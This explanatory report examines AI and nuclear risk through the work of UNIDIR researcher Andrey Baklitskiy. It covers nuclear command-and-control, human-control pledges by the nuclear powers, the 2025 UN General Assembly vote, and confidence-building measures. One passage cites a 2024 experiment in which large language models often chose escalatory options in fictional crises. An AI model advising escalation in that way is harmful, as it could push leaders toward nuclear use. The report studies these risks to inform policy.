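# Andrey Baklitskiy on reducing AI-related nuclear risk among the nuclear powers

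## Baklitskiy's work and how AI affects nuclear risk

Andrey Baklitskiy is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a Geneva-based institute funded mainly by voluntary contributions from states. He leads its work on nuclear risk reduction, which covers measures that make the use of nuclear weapons less likely while the weapons still exist, such as hotlines, notifications and talks about nuclear doctrine. The subject now includes artificial intelligence because nuclear-armed states are adopting it in their armed forces, and some of those uses could affect whether and how a war turns nuclear.

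Much of the diplomacy concerns the P5, the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as having nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the treaty, these five undertake to pursue disarmament, and most other states forgo nuclear weapons. The parties review the treaty at periodic conferences. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

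Baklitskiy spent his earlier career largely in Russian institutions, including as a programme director at the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nuclear non-proliferation, and a senior research fellow at MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. His UNIDIR staff profile, *Andrey Baklitskiy*, also lists him as a member of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists. He told German Selyavin, in the PIR Center's interview series *Без галстука* ("Without a Tie"), that he started on nuclear questions in 2011, the year the New START treaty on US and Russian strategic weapons took effect, and that the state of the world has worsened since. He regards it as an open question whether nuclear deterrence works, and how. In his view, nobody can run the experiment, fortunately, so people often choose the theory closest to their own outlook. He is interested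 in how states and their leaders decide what counts as a risk and where it comes from.

None of Baklitskiy's known publications is devoted to AI. The closest is *Nuclear Risks* (2024), a report he wrote with his UNIDIR colleague Sarah Ruth Opatowski. It summarises what 14 non-governmental experts from the P5, including former officials, said at a retreat in Montreux. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous. Most of the report gives the participants' opinions, which Baklitskiy and Opatowski do not necessarily share.

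### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. In a state with a full early-warning system, satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track the missile. Computers and duty crews then assess the signals and either issue a warning or dismiss them as a fault or a harmless launch.

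AI could help a good deal at both points by sifting more data than a crew can and picking out patterns. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, calls a blanket ban on AI in NC3 "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, because he expects large gains in early warning and detection. Marion Messmer is more guarded, arguing in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better. One difficulty is that no state has records of a real nuclear missile attack from which a system could learn, so its designers would have to rely on tests and simulations.

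After a warning, officers and intelligence staff try to work out who fired, at what, and whether more is coming. Software that helps with these judgements is called a decision-support system. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish systems that organise data, predict events or recommend a course of action. They expect AI to do well where physics governs the answer, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and much worse at inferring an adversary's intentions. Leaders need to know those intentions more than anything else at this stage.

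The next step is the launch decision, which rests with one leader in France, Russia and the United States but may require a collective body's approval in China. AI could draft or rank the options. McGuire wants AI's role to stop at this step, with that decision left to the president. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus on this limit, including a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

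The order finally travels down a chain of command, which differs from state to state, to the crews who carry it out. AI could help keep communications working under attack. The weapon itself may also have some autonomy. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate on its own once deployed. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest several layers of human authorisation before any nuclear use, to protect against technical failure and the bias that a machine's advice can introduce.

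Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI is already used in this chain. SIPRI (2024) points to technological and logistical obstacles that could limit or slow AI adoption in the nuclear domain.

### Effects from outside the nuclear chain

A ban on AI in NC3 would leave much of the nuclear risk in place, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore concentrate on AI in conventional forces and describe several ways it could lead to nuclear use.

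The simplest way AI could raise nuclear risk is by speeding up the fighting. Leaders would have less time to check what they hear, so they would be more likely to misread events and overreact. The danger is greatest for Russia and the United States, which keep forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. France has no such policy. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

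Bad advice is harder to guard against. The layout of a screen or the phrasing of a summary can tilt a leader towards an attack even if the system does not recommend one. When nobody can see how the system reached its output, its users cannot tell what context it has missed. They may also accept the output without scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias, and time pressure encourages this even in users who understand the system well. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which large language models often picked escalatory options in fictional crises. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a current model would advise. A more lasting concern is that such choices are difficult to explain afterwards.

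AI could also threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Better surveillance and targeting help an attacker find mobile missiles, submarines and command posts. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first, and its rival may be emboldened to attack them.

Destroying hardened and dispersed targets still takes very large forces, and Chernavskikh and Palayer think that the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably survive in the near term. They see more danger for smaller arsenals such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. Russian experts at the UNIDIR retreat nevertheless put a disarming strike, possibly one that mixed nuclear and conventional weapons, among Moscow's main nuclear risks. One counterargument raised at the retreat was that nobody could hide the preparations for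 an operation of that size. Even a mistaken belief that AI has made such a strike feasible may be enough to change how a government deploys its forces.

### Four types of nuclear use

Participants at the retreat worked from four scenarios that Baklitskiy and Opatowski take from a framework Wilfred Wan wrote for UNIDIR in 2019. The framework is about nuclear weapons in general, and the links to AI below come from other analysts, except those marked as inferences.

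*Doctrinal use* is the use of nuclear weapons under the conditions set out in a state's declared policy, mainly retaliation, with some allowance for ambiguity. AI could raise the risk of such use because, as Chernavskikh and Palayer argue, AI-enhanced weapons may drive governments to broaden those conditions. They cite Russia's revised 2024 doctrine, which explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response. This example only partly supports their argument, since the doctrine covers drones with or without AI.

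*Escalatory use* happens in a crisis or a conflict, whether or not doctrine foresees it. In a later chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, Wan (2025) argues that the deployment of AI, along with other capabilities, is "fundamentally changing notions of escalation". Chernavskikh and Palayer give an example in which one state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

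Inadvertent escalation is a slide into nuclear use that no side intended. One participant at the retreat thought it had become the defining scenario for many risk-reduction efforts. Part of its appeal is political, because the nuclear powers can work on it with familiar tools such as crisis communication channels, without giving up their doctrines or the deliberate ambiguity in them.

*Unauthorised use* covers rogue officials and non-state groups, including the use of stolen or crude devices. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that attackers could extract sensitive data from military AI models and use it to locate key facilities, personnel or assets. They are writing about a state's adversaries, but the same data would presumably help a group planning a theft.

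*Accidental use* results from error, such as a technical malfunction combined with human fallibility. AI might reduce this risk or increase it. Messmer hopes it will improve early warning, while Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists machine miscalculation and AI-induced accidents among the dangers discussed in a growing literature. The usual historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the case to show the value of human doubt. It also shows that the older, simpler warning system could make a grave error, which is a reason to want a better one.

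The types overlap. For example, a false alarm during an escalating war could cause an accidental launch that is still consistent with doctrine.

### Why the risk resists definition

Baklitskiy and Opatowski argue that nuclear risk is hard to define, partly because it changes with time and place and its causes reinforce one another. Some risk is also inherent in deterrence, which works by making an adversary afraid of what might happen. People who talk about reducing nuclear risk therefore often mean only the part they find unacceptable.

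Judgements of risk are also subjective. A government weighs the danger of using nuclear weapons against the danger of holding back, which might include suffering a first strike or losing the state. Each side often sees its adversary's conduct as the only source of risk. Nobody will ever know the full range of risks, because nuclear programmes are secret, states deliberately keep their intentions vague, and complex systems behave in ways no one predicts.

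AI makes most of these difficulties worse. When one government buys a surveillance system to get better warning of an attack, its rival may see preparation for a disarming strike, and an outsider has little way to tell which it is.

AI also increases the number of states involved in nuclear risk. Baklitskiy and Opatowski write that as nuclear capabilities converge with non-nuclear ones such as cyber and AI, states without nuclear weapons should take part in the discussion, above all the allies of nuclear powers. Such a state might contribute to an ally's nuclear missions or be able to threaten another country's nuclear forces. Either would make the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states less clear.

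A discussion confined to the P5 would leave out Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia in June 2025, in an operation called Spider Web. SIPRI (2026) notes that AI played a part in training the drones. Ukraine had already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. SIPRI calls on nuclear-armed states to engage non-nuclear states as they map how a conflict could escalate.

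### Baklitskiy on nuclear decisions

The 2024 report says little about what to do about AI. Experts at the retreat asked whether emerging technology would be a good topic for the P5 or too ambitious and untimely. The report says that any discussion of AI and nuclear weapons could build on the concept of responsible use of AI, but it does not define what responsible use would require. Baklitskiy has not developed the idea under his own name.

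Baklitskiy discusses how leaders might behave under nuclear attack in *Dynamite makes a poor building material* (UNIDIR, 2025), his commentary on Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, in which an unknown attacker fires a single missile at the United States. The commentary does not mention AI, but it covers the few minutes of warning, assessment and decision in which AI might advise a president.

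Baklitskiy defends the film against specialists who found its plot implausible. He grants that the United States would probably locate the launch point more precisely than it does in the film. But if the missile came from an unidentified submarine, knowing the launch point would not help much, especially within the film's 18 minutes. More accurate sensors, with or without AI, would not solve this problem, because a launch position does not show who gave the order.

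Baklitskiy says the president in the film has no immediate military need to fire back, because command and control is still intact. The psychological and political pressure could still be enormous, and he finds it "all too plausible" that advisers would call restraint a weakness that invites further attacks. This complicates the argument about speed, since even a system that gave a leader several more minutes would not remove the fear of looking weak. Baklitskiy adds that many other nuclear-armed states would have no time to deliberate at all, because they lack robust early warning and might learn of an incoming missile only when it hit.

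His larger point is that nobody designed the present system of deterrence, with its nine nuclear-armed states and missiles that cross oceans in minutes. It developed piece by piece, and people fitted their theories to it afterwards. "It has worked so far," he writes, but in his view everyone is only managing the risk, and a government can do everything right and still have to choose among catastrophes.

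## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

The nuclear powers' main public response to AI so far has been the human-control pledge, a state's public commitment that humans, not machines, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) has now made a statement of this kind. Some of the pledges cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information that leads to it. In his known writings and interviews, Baklitskiy does not assess these pledges, the 2024 statement by China and the United States, or the chance that Russia and the rest of the P5 could agree on one text.

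### The wording, from 2022 to 2026

The British government promised in its June 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. It urged other nuclear powers to do the same. The Arms Control Association includes the text in its factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects most of the pledges.

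Two months later France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in a joint paper for the NPT review conference. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a sovereign decision on nuclear use. On a natural reading, "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand. The United States used nearly the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, but wrote of a human "in the loop" and covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

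In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean said the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," the other two members of the P5, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. That September, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produced a Blueprint for Action that repeated the three Western powers' commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries backed the principle, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), but China and Russia did not.

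China agreed to part of this two months later. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only pledge on the Arms Control Association's list that a Western nuclear power made with a rival. Agreement required a narrower text, which covers the decision but not the information behind it. Within three weeks, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments needed to do more.

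In its next statement, a white paper of November 2025, China's government called for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and to keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control. This wording is broader and vaguer, and because it does not name nuclear weapons, it adds little to what Xi had already accepted in Lima. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, was more direct in February 2026, when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

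In May 2026 the Trump administration kept its predecessor's policy, promising in its national report for that year's NPT review conference to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The report omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to", which may be simple editing or may leave more room to decide which steps need a person.

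### Russia's position

Russia's nearest equivalent to a pledge is in its report to the 2026 conference. Russia says there, according to an unofficial machine translation, that it ensures human judgment and participation "play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. Russia presents this as its practice rather than a promise to other states, but the statement gives Washington much of what Dean had asked for.

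Russia's fullest statement on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons. The statement, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, is a comment responding to a General Assembly resolution of December 2024. Russia wrote it for the Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025). In June 2026, Russia still referred to this comment for its principles on military AI (Russian Federation, 2026).

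A nuclear pledge covers only who makes the launch decision, while Russia's comment is about whether anyone can intervene in a weapon system that is already running. Russia calls human control an important limit, and wants either an operator or a "higher-level control system" to be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. It does not say that a person must run the higher-level system. Each state would choose its own methods, which need not involve direct control. They could include limits on the types of target or the area of operation, realistic testing, trained operators and quality checks during manufacture.

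Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop the weapon. Russia's minimum condition is closer to "on the loop". The comment does not apply this condition to nuclear forces, but if Russia did, the condition would allow more automation than the Western pledges do.

The two approaches also differ on AI's role in handling information. Russia lists giving priority to AI in collecting and processing data for military decisions as one way to reduce risk, while the three Western powers say humans must stay involved at this stage. Both could be right, since AI can catch some errors and introduce others when it processes data.

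Russia resists anything more because it sees no convincing case for new restrictions on weapons that use AI and considers existing international law sufficient. It also argues that terms such as "meaningful human control" have nothing to do with law and only politicise the debate, and it rejects the Western concept of "responsible" AI use, which it says rests on disputed criteria. Baklitskiy and Opatowski suggested in their 2024 report that talks on AI and nuclear weapons could build on responsible use, but Moscow would object to that starting point.

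Russia's preferred forum is an expert group on autonomous weapons that works by consensus, so every member, including Russia, has a veto. The group is part of a convention on conventional weapons, so it would be an odd place to settle questions of nuclear launch. Russia calls the REAIM summits divisive because they leave out many states and produce texts that Russia had no part in writing.

Russian diplomats also raise a broader objection that would apply to a joint pledge on AI. Belousov (2026), the head of the Russian delegation, argued in his speech to the NPT conference, *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, that no model for reducing nuclear danger will be viable until the nuclear powers remove the root causes of their conflict. He accused the three Western powers of discrediting their own talk of risk reduction by courting a direct military confrontation.

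The same speech offers some evidence that a P5 text is possible. Belousov took credit on Russia's behalf for the P5 leaders' January 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war, and called on all five to stand by it. Little in the Lima wording conflicts with what Russia now says about its own forces. The greater obstacle is that Moscow is unwilling to sign new risk-reduction texts with the West while relations are this bad.

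### The 2025 vote at the General Assembly

In autumn 2025 Mexico asked all UN members to endorse a version of the pledges. The General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those voting against. China abstained, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

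The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than most of the pledges. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. They urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states voluntarily how they put this into practice. The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

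France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the resolution, even though its preamble approvingly quotes their own words from the Lima statement and the Franco-British commitment. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then restated their 2022 promise. The objection has some basis, because the only passage on benefits concerns disarmament, for example using AI to verify it, and omits the better early warning that many officials hope for.

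Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, analysts at RSIS, a research school in Singapore, write in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. India abstained. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate confirmed that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but said that states did not share an understanding of the concepts involved and should not stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland voted in favour but complained at the same meeting that the text ignored what is specific about human control in the nuclear field.

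These votes are poor evidence that anyone wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations that others could later hold them to. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat similarly argue in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that the major powers wished to avoid commitments that might constrain their strategy. The Western explanation fits this reading, since the three governments repeated the substance of their pledge but would not let the Assembly rewrite it. Washington also has its own reason. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", although it had supported a similar text a year earlier.

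### A false alarm with a human in charge

A country can keep its pledge to leave humans in control of nuclear launch and still end up in a nuclear war. For example, during a tense standoff, an AI system that combines satellite and radar data could report 40 missiles heading for the country's silos when nobody has fired any. The system, trained on simulated surprise attacks, has misclassified an odd pattern of reflected light as a real attack.

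The duty officer sees a high confidence score with no explanation and forwards the warning. An adviser tells the leader that the missiles will land in 12 minutes and that the country will lose its silos unless it launches before then. The leader asks whether the system is reliable, and the adviser replies that it has passed every test. The leader orders a launch, and crews check the order and carry it out.

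The Lima pledge was kept, because a human made the decision. The broader Western pledge was probably kept too, since a person read the warning, another presented it and others carried out the order. There might be a breach under a stricter reading of "control", for instance one that required the officer to check the warning against data that the AI had not processed. The nuclear powers have not agreed on such a reading.

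Past cases show that people overseeing a machine sometimes catch its mistakes, but not always. The satellites Stanislav Petrov was monitoring had misread sunlight on clouds as missiles. He doubted the warning partly because he knew the system was new and relatively untested, and his superiors reprimanded him for departing from protocol. Messmer compares this with the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators.

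More accurate software would help, though perhaps less than its makers hope. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and the warning system raises a serious false alarm once every 20 years. Any given alarm is then 50 times as likely to be false as true. An AI system that cut false alarms by 90% would still leave each alarm five times as likely to be false. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so a leader would have more reason to believe the warning.

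The risk depends on how often false alarms occur multiplied by how often a leader acts on one. If a leader would launch on 1 in 100 false alarms from the old system but 1 in 10 from the new one, because everyone trusts it more, the tenfold gain in accuracy is lost. A human-control pledge does not limit that trust or ease the fear of looking weak that Baklitskiy described.

In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Klare and Xiaodon Liang also propose that states separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry the results from one to the other. This would stop a software fault from leading directly to a launch. But in the example above, where people already carry the warning at each stage, it would help only if one of them had enough time and independent evidence to doubt the warning.

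### Undefined terms and no verification

States have not settled what the central terms mean. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) describes limited clarity about national positions and the meanings of "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the P5, similarly found that all five states accept the idea of a human in the loop, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

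The gap matters most at the information stage. One government might think "human involvement" requires an analyst to examine the raw sensor data, while another might think it is enough for an officer to click to forward a summary. Both could sign the same pledge in good faith. Russia also wants common terminology, though it dislikes the terms proposed so far, so definitions may be one of the few subjects where it and the West could usefully cooperate.

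Verification is a harder problem, and none of the pledges provides for it. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a warning on an officer's screen came from a neural network or an older program. A government could also replace the software the day after an inspection, so outsiders might learn of a broken pledge only from a leak or after a launch. Mennesson and Harjani stress that confidence in nuclear command systems, which are isolated and opaque by design, depends on verifying the integrity of any AI inside them.

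### The value of a pledge

The best argument for pledges is that they require little of states and have spread. A US national commission on AI recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since endorsed human control in some form; Israel and North Korea are not on the Arms Control Association's list. In the United States, the consensus that Shanahan sees has survived a change of president. Congress has also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Such a norm could give officers and officials a reason to refuse if someone later proposed automatic launch.

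Critics reply that the promise was easy to make because it forbids something no leader wanted to do. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the Lima statement as "low-hanging fruit", since fully autonomous nuclear weapons were never very likely.

In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz give a reason to doubt this. A threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe when carrying it out would invite the destruction of one's own country. A rival may expect any sane leader to back down at the last moment. A leader who hands launch authority to a computer can no longer back down, which makes the threat more credible and can be an advantage in a confrontation.

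They also warn that computers fail, and that Cold War false alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation. But if they are right about the advantage, the pledges rule out something a government might want, and it would be most tempted to break them in a crisis. The argument also matters for verification, because an automatic system frightens a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a state that built one to make threats would have to reveal it. Rivals would get no such clue if a state secretly relied on AI in early warning, where the false alarm in the example began.

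A pledge could also do harm if a government treated it as sufficient. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have focused on keeping a human in the loop, even as the technology has advanced quickly. Supporters hoped that agreement on this point would lead to talks on other issues. By July 2026, 20 months after Lima, the Arms Control Association could find no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement the principle.

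## Dialogue, transparency and confidence-building between rivals

Governments that cannot inspect each other's software can still talk, give notice of missile tests and share information about their forces. These confidence-building measures let rivals check or predict each other's conduct without limiting weapons. Most date from the Cold War and do not address AI, but governments could extend some to cover it.

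Baklitskiy's fullest treatment of these measures is his 2024 report with Opatowski on the Montreux retreat, a two-day event UNIDIR held in 2023. They attribute ideas to "a US expert" or to the group, and they record proposals that contradict one another. The views are the participants' and not necessarily Baklitskiy's.

The participants broadly agreed that political deadlock limited what anyone could do. They advised the P5 to start with easy subjects and stay within what each government was comfortable with. One example was cooperation between the US and Russian coast guards, which still worked together to rescue fishermen in the Bering Sea. A nuclear equivalent might be technical talks between the firefighters who protect nuclear sites from wildfires.

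### Talks among the P5

The five governments consult regularly through the P5 process, and experts from the five countries also meet unofficially. Both kinds of meeting cover nuclear doctrines, security concerns and the meaning of terms, and are meant to reduce misperception. Two examples of misperception came up at the retreat. Chinese experts had once wrongly believed that the United States had a programme of intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. The United States had debated what deters China much less than what deters Russia, which left it partly "flying blind".

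These talks could cover AI with little change, since a discussion of doctrine can include the role of software in warning and decision-making. Some experts at Montreux also thought the P5 could jointly recognise that a president or prime minister must be the top authority in nuclear decisions. This would come close to a pledge of human control, though they did not present it as an AI measure.

Others doubted that the P5 were ready to discuss emerging technology, since the five already disagree about more basic matters. China and Russia generally prefer to discuss how to prevent the first use of nuclear weapons, while the United States and NATO tend to prefer discussing how to manage escalation at every stage. One British expert thought that a common agenda was really a matter for China, Russia and the United States.

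A bigger obstacle is the dispute over compartmentalisation, which means keeping talks on nuclear risk separate from wider political quarrels so that they can continue when relations are bad. Participants observed that some nuclear-armed states increasingly reject this approach. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a UNIDIR compendium of official proposals made between 2015 and 2024, records both positions. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that includes Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, wants nuclear talks insulated from other issues. Russia has called for a comprehensive dialogue on the root causes of conflict among the P5.

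Russia's position has some logic, because a war over Ukraine creates more nuclear danger than a missing hotline. But it also means that governments do the least to prevent accidents when accidents are most dangerous. A faulty warning system threatens both sides whatever they think about Ukraine, so AI errors seem a good subject for separate talks. Moscow has not made that exception, and *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an analysis of Russia's report to this year's NPT conference, concludes that Russia will not take up risk-reduction measures through the P5.

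Unofficial meetings are easier to hold because the participants don't commit their governments to anything, but they have less effect. By the time of the retreat, even these meetings had come under pressure.

### Military contacts, hotlines and notifications

The experts at Montreux also wanted armed forces to resume regular contacts, in which officers explain incidents, exercises and deployments to each other. This makes it less likely that one side will mistake a routine activity for an attack. Officers could also use these meetings to agree on what to do when an unmanned aircraft or vessel behaves strangely, since the cause might be a software fault rather than an order. However, governments tend to suspend such contacts when relations deteriorate.

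A hotline is a permanent link between leaders or military commands for emergencies. Washington and Moscow agreed to set one up in 1963, and Washington and Beijing did so in 1998. If an AI warning system raised a false alarm, a leader could use a hotline to ask the supposed attacker whether it had fired. The rival would deny it either way, so the answer would help only if the leader had some other reason to doubt the alarm. French experts at the retreat questioned whether such channels were still useful with relations so poor. They added that discussions of hotlines can overlook the leaders who have to decide whether to use them. China has argued that preventing crises should come before managing them.

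Notifications work before a crisis begins. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other the launch and impact areas of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours before launching them. A 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of major strategic exercises. The two countries send these messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, one in each capital. The American centre handled about 24,000 notifications under the New START treaty, according to Opatowski. A wider arrangement, the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, has 138 subscribing states, including four of the P5.

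A warning crew can compare a launch on its screen with the launch notices it has received, and an AI system could do this faster. This would prevent false alarms caused by real but harmless launches, but not those caused by satellites registering a launch that never happened, as in the alarm Stanislav Petrov handled.

Giving notice of changes to AI itself would be harder. Satellites and radars can confirm that a missile flew when and where its owner said it would, but outsiders cannot see a software update. A government might still announce that it had introduced AI into early warning, much as it announces a military exercise, but its rivals would have to take its word for it.

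### Transparency and predictability

Transparency measures reveal what a state has and what it plans. Non-nuclear states have asked the P5 to report the number, type and status of their warheads regularly and in a standard form. Some also want governments to declassify records of past close calls, which would help in judging how people and warning systems fail together. Without such information, each side tends to plan for the worst. A Chinese expert at Montreux thought China should enlarge its arsenal until it believed its threat was convincing. A US expert replied, in effect, that the United States could hardly negotiate further limits with Russia while Chinese forces appeared unconstrained.

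The P5 accepted in a joint paper that more openness about doctrine reduces misperception, but noted that some deterrence strategies depend on ambiguity. Secrecy also protects forces that an enemy might otherwise find and destroy. Russia went further in its 2026 report to the NPT conference, warning that "an ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks.

One suggestion at the retreat was that Russia and China might be more interested in "deeper predictability" than in transparency. Baklitskiy and Opatowski do not define the phrase, but it plausibly means knowing what a state will do rather than what it possesses. A US expert's proposal for China illustrates the difference. Without having to open its bases, Beijing would publish a ten-year plan with caps on its weapons, which would hold unless circumstances changed greatly.

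For AI, making states more predictable is a better way to build confidence than counting systems. Inspectors can count warheads, but a rival would learn almost nothing from the number of AI models in a command system. It would learn more from knowing which tasks a state will not automate, how the state tests a system before relying on it, and whether it would announce a change of policy. A government could disclose all of this without exposing its code. But such disclosures are only as credible as the record of the state that makes them, and the P5 have little trust in one another.

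A US expert, possibly the same one, also proposed that China separate its nuclear launch sites from its conventional ones. This would lower the risk that an enemy, perhaps guided by AI targeting software, would hit a nuclear missile while aiming at a conventional one. It would also show the enemy where the nuclear missiles are, which gives Beijing a good reason to refuse.

### Talks with states outside the P5

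Participants saw an opportunity for dialogue that includes India and Pakistan. Russia, China and the West all have working relations with both countries, so such meetings might continue despite disputes among the P5. They could begin with nuclear security, on which Pakistan has a national training centre recognised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). AI would be a natural later subject. Pakistan has already proposed a multilateral framework for emerging technologies, with legally binding rules.

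Non-nuclear states can apply pressure and draw public attention to the issue. One participant observed that there is little discussion of what nuclear use would do to neighbouring countries, which have an obvious interest. Arms Control Today (2026) reported in July that many participants at UN talks on military AI in Geneva insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. Most of the discussion, however, was about conventional operations. Such large meetings can help develop shared expectations, but officers from rival nuclear powers are unlikely to discuss the weaknesses of their warning systems there.

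### Proposals specific to AI

Official proposals on AI and nuclear risk are still general. Opatowski found that states called for further discussion, a comprehensive assessment of emerging technologies, or norms of responsible military use. Researchers outside government have made more specific proposals, but Baklitskiy does not comment on them in his known writings and interviews.

Several proposals come from the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a review of Russian writing that the think tank commissioned from a non-governmental expert. The first is to add AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 published in 2022. Experts at Montreux also wanted to continue the glossary, though for older terms such as deterrence and strategic stability. New definitions would take little effort and reveal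 no secrets. They would make it easier to tell whether two governments had promised the same thing, though they would not show how any system works.

The second proposal is "fear-mapping". Experts from each state would list everything they fear from AI in nuclear command, analyse each fear and work out how to avoid the danger. UNIDIR used a similar method at Montreux when it asked experts from each country to describe that country's main nuclear risks. The exercise would show which fears the rivals share and might show that some are unfounded, though a government that keeps its programme secret will find it hard to reassure others.

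The review's more ambitious suggestion is that states examine whether a promise of non-interference could protect AI used in nuclear forces, for example by putting certain targets off-limits to cyberattack. Moscow and Washington made a similar promise in their arms control treaties, agreeing not to obstruct the satellites and other technical means that each used to check compliance. Both sides would benefit, since an attacker who corrupts a rival's warning data could set off a false alarm that leads the rival to launch against it. But a state that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell spying from sabotage, and few intelligence services would agree to stop spying on nuclear command systems.

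The review also recommends learning from fields where safety audits are more mature and holding regular meetings that include people who build AI. It recommends that states examine auxiliary systems as well as command systems, because a fault in one could spread to the other.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and Williams argues that AI may invalidate both assumptions. She also notes that people who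 build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

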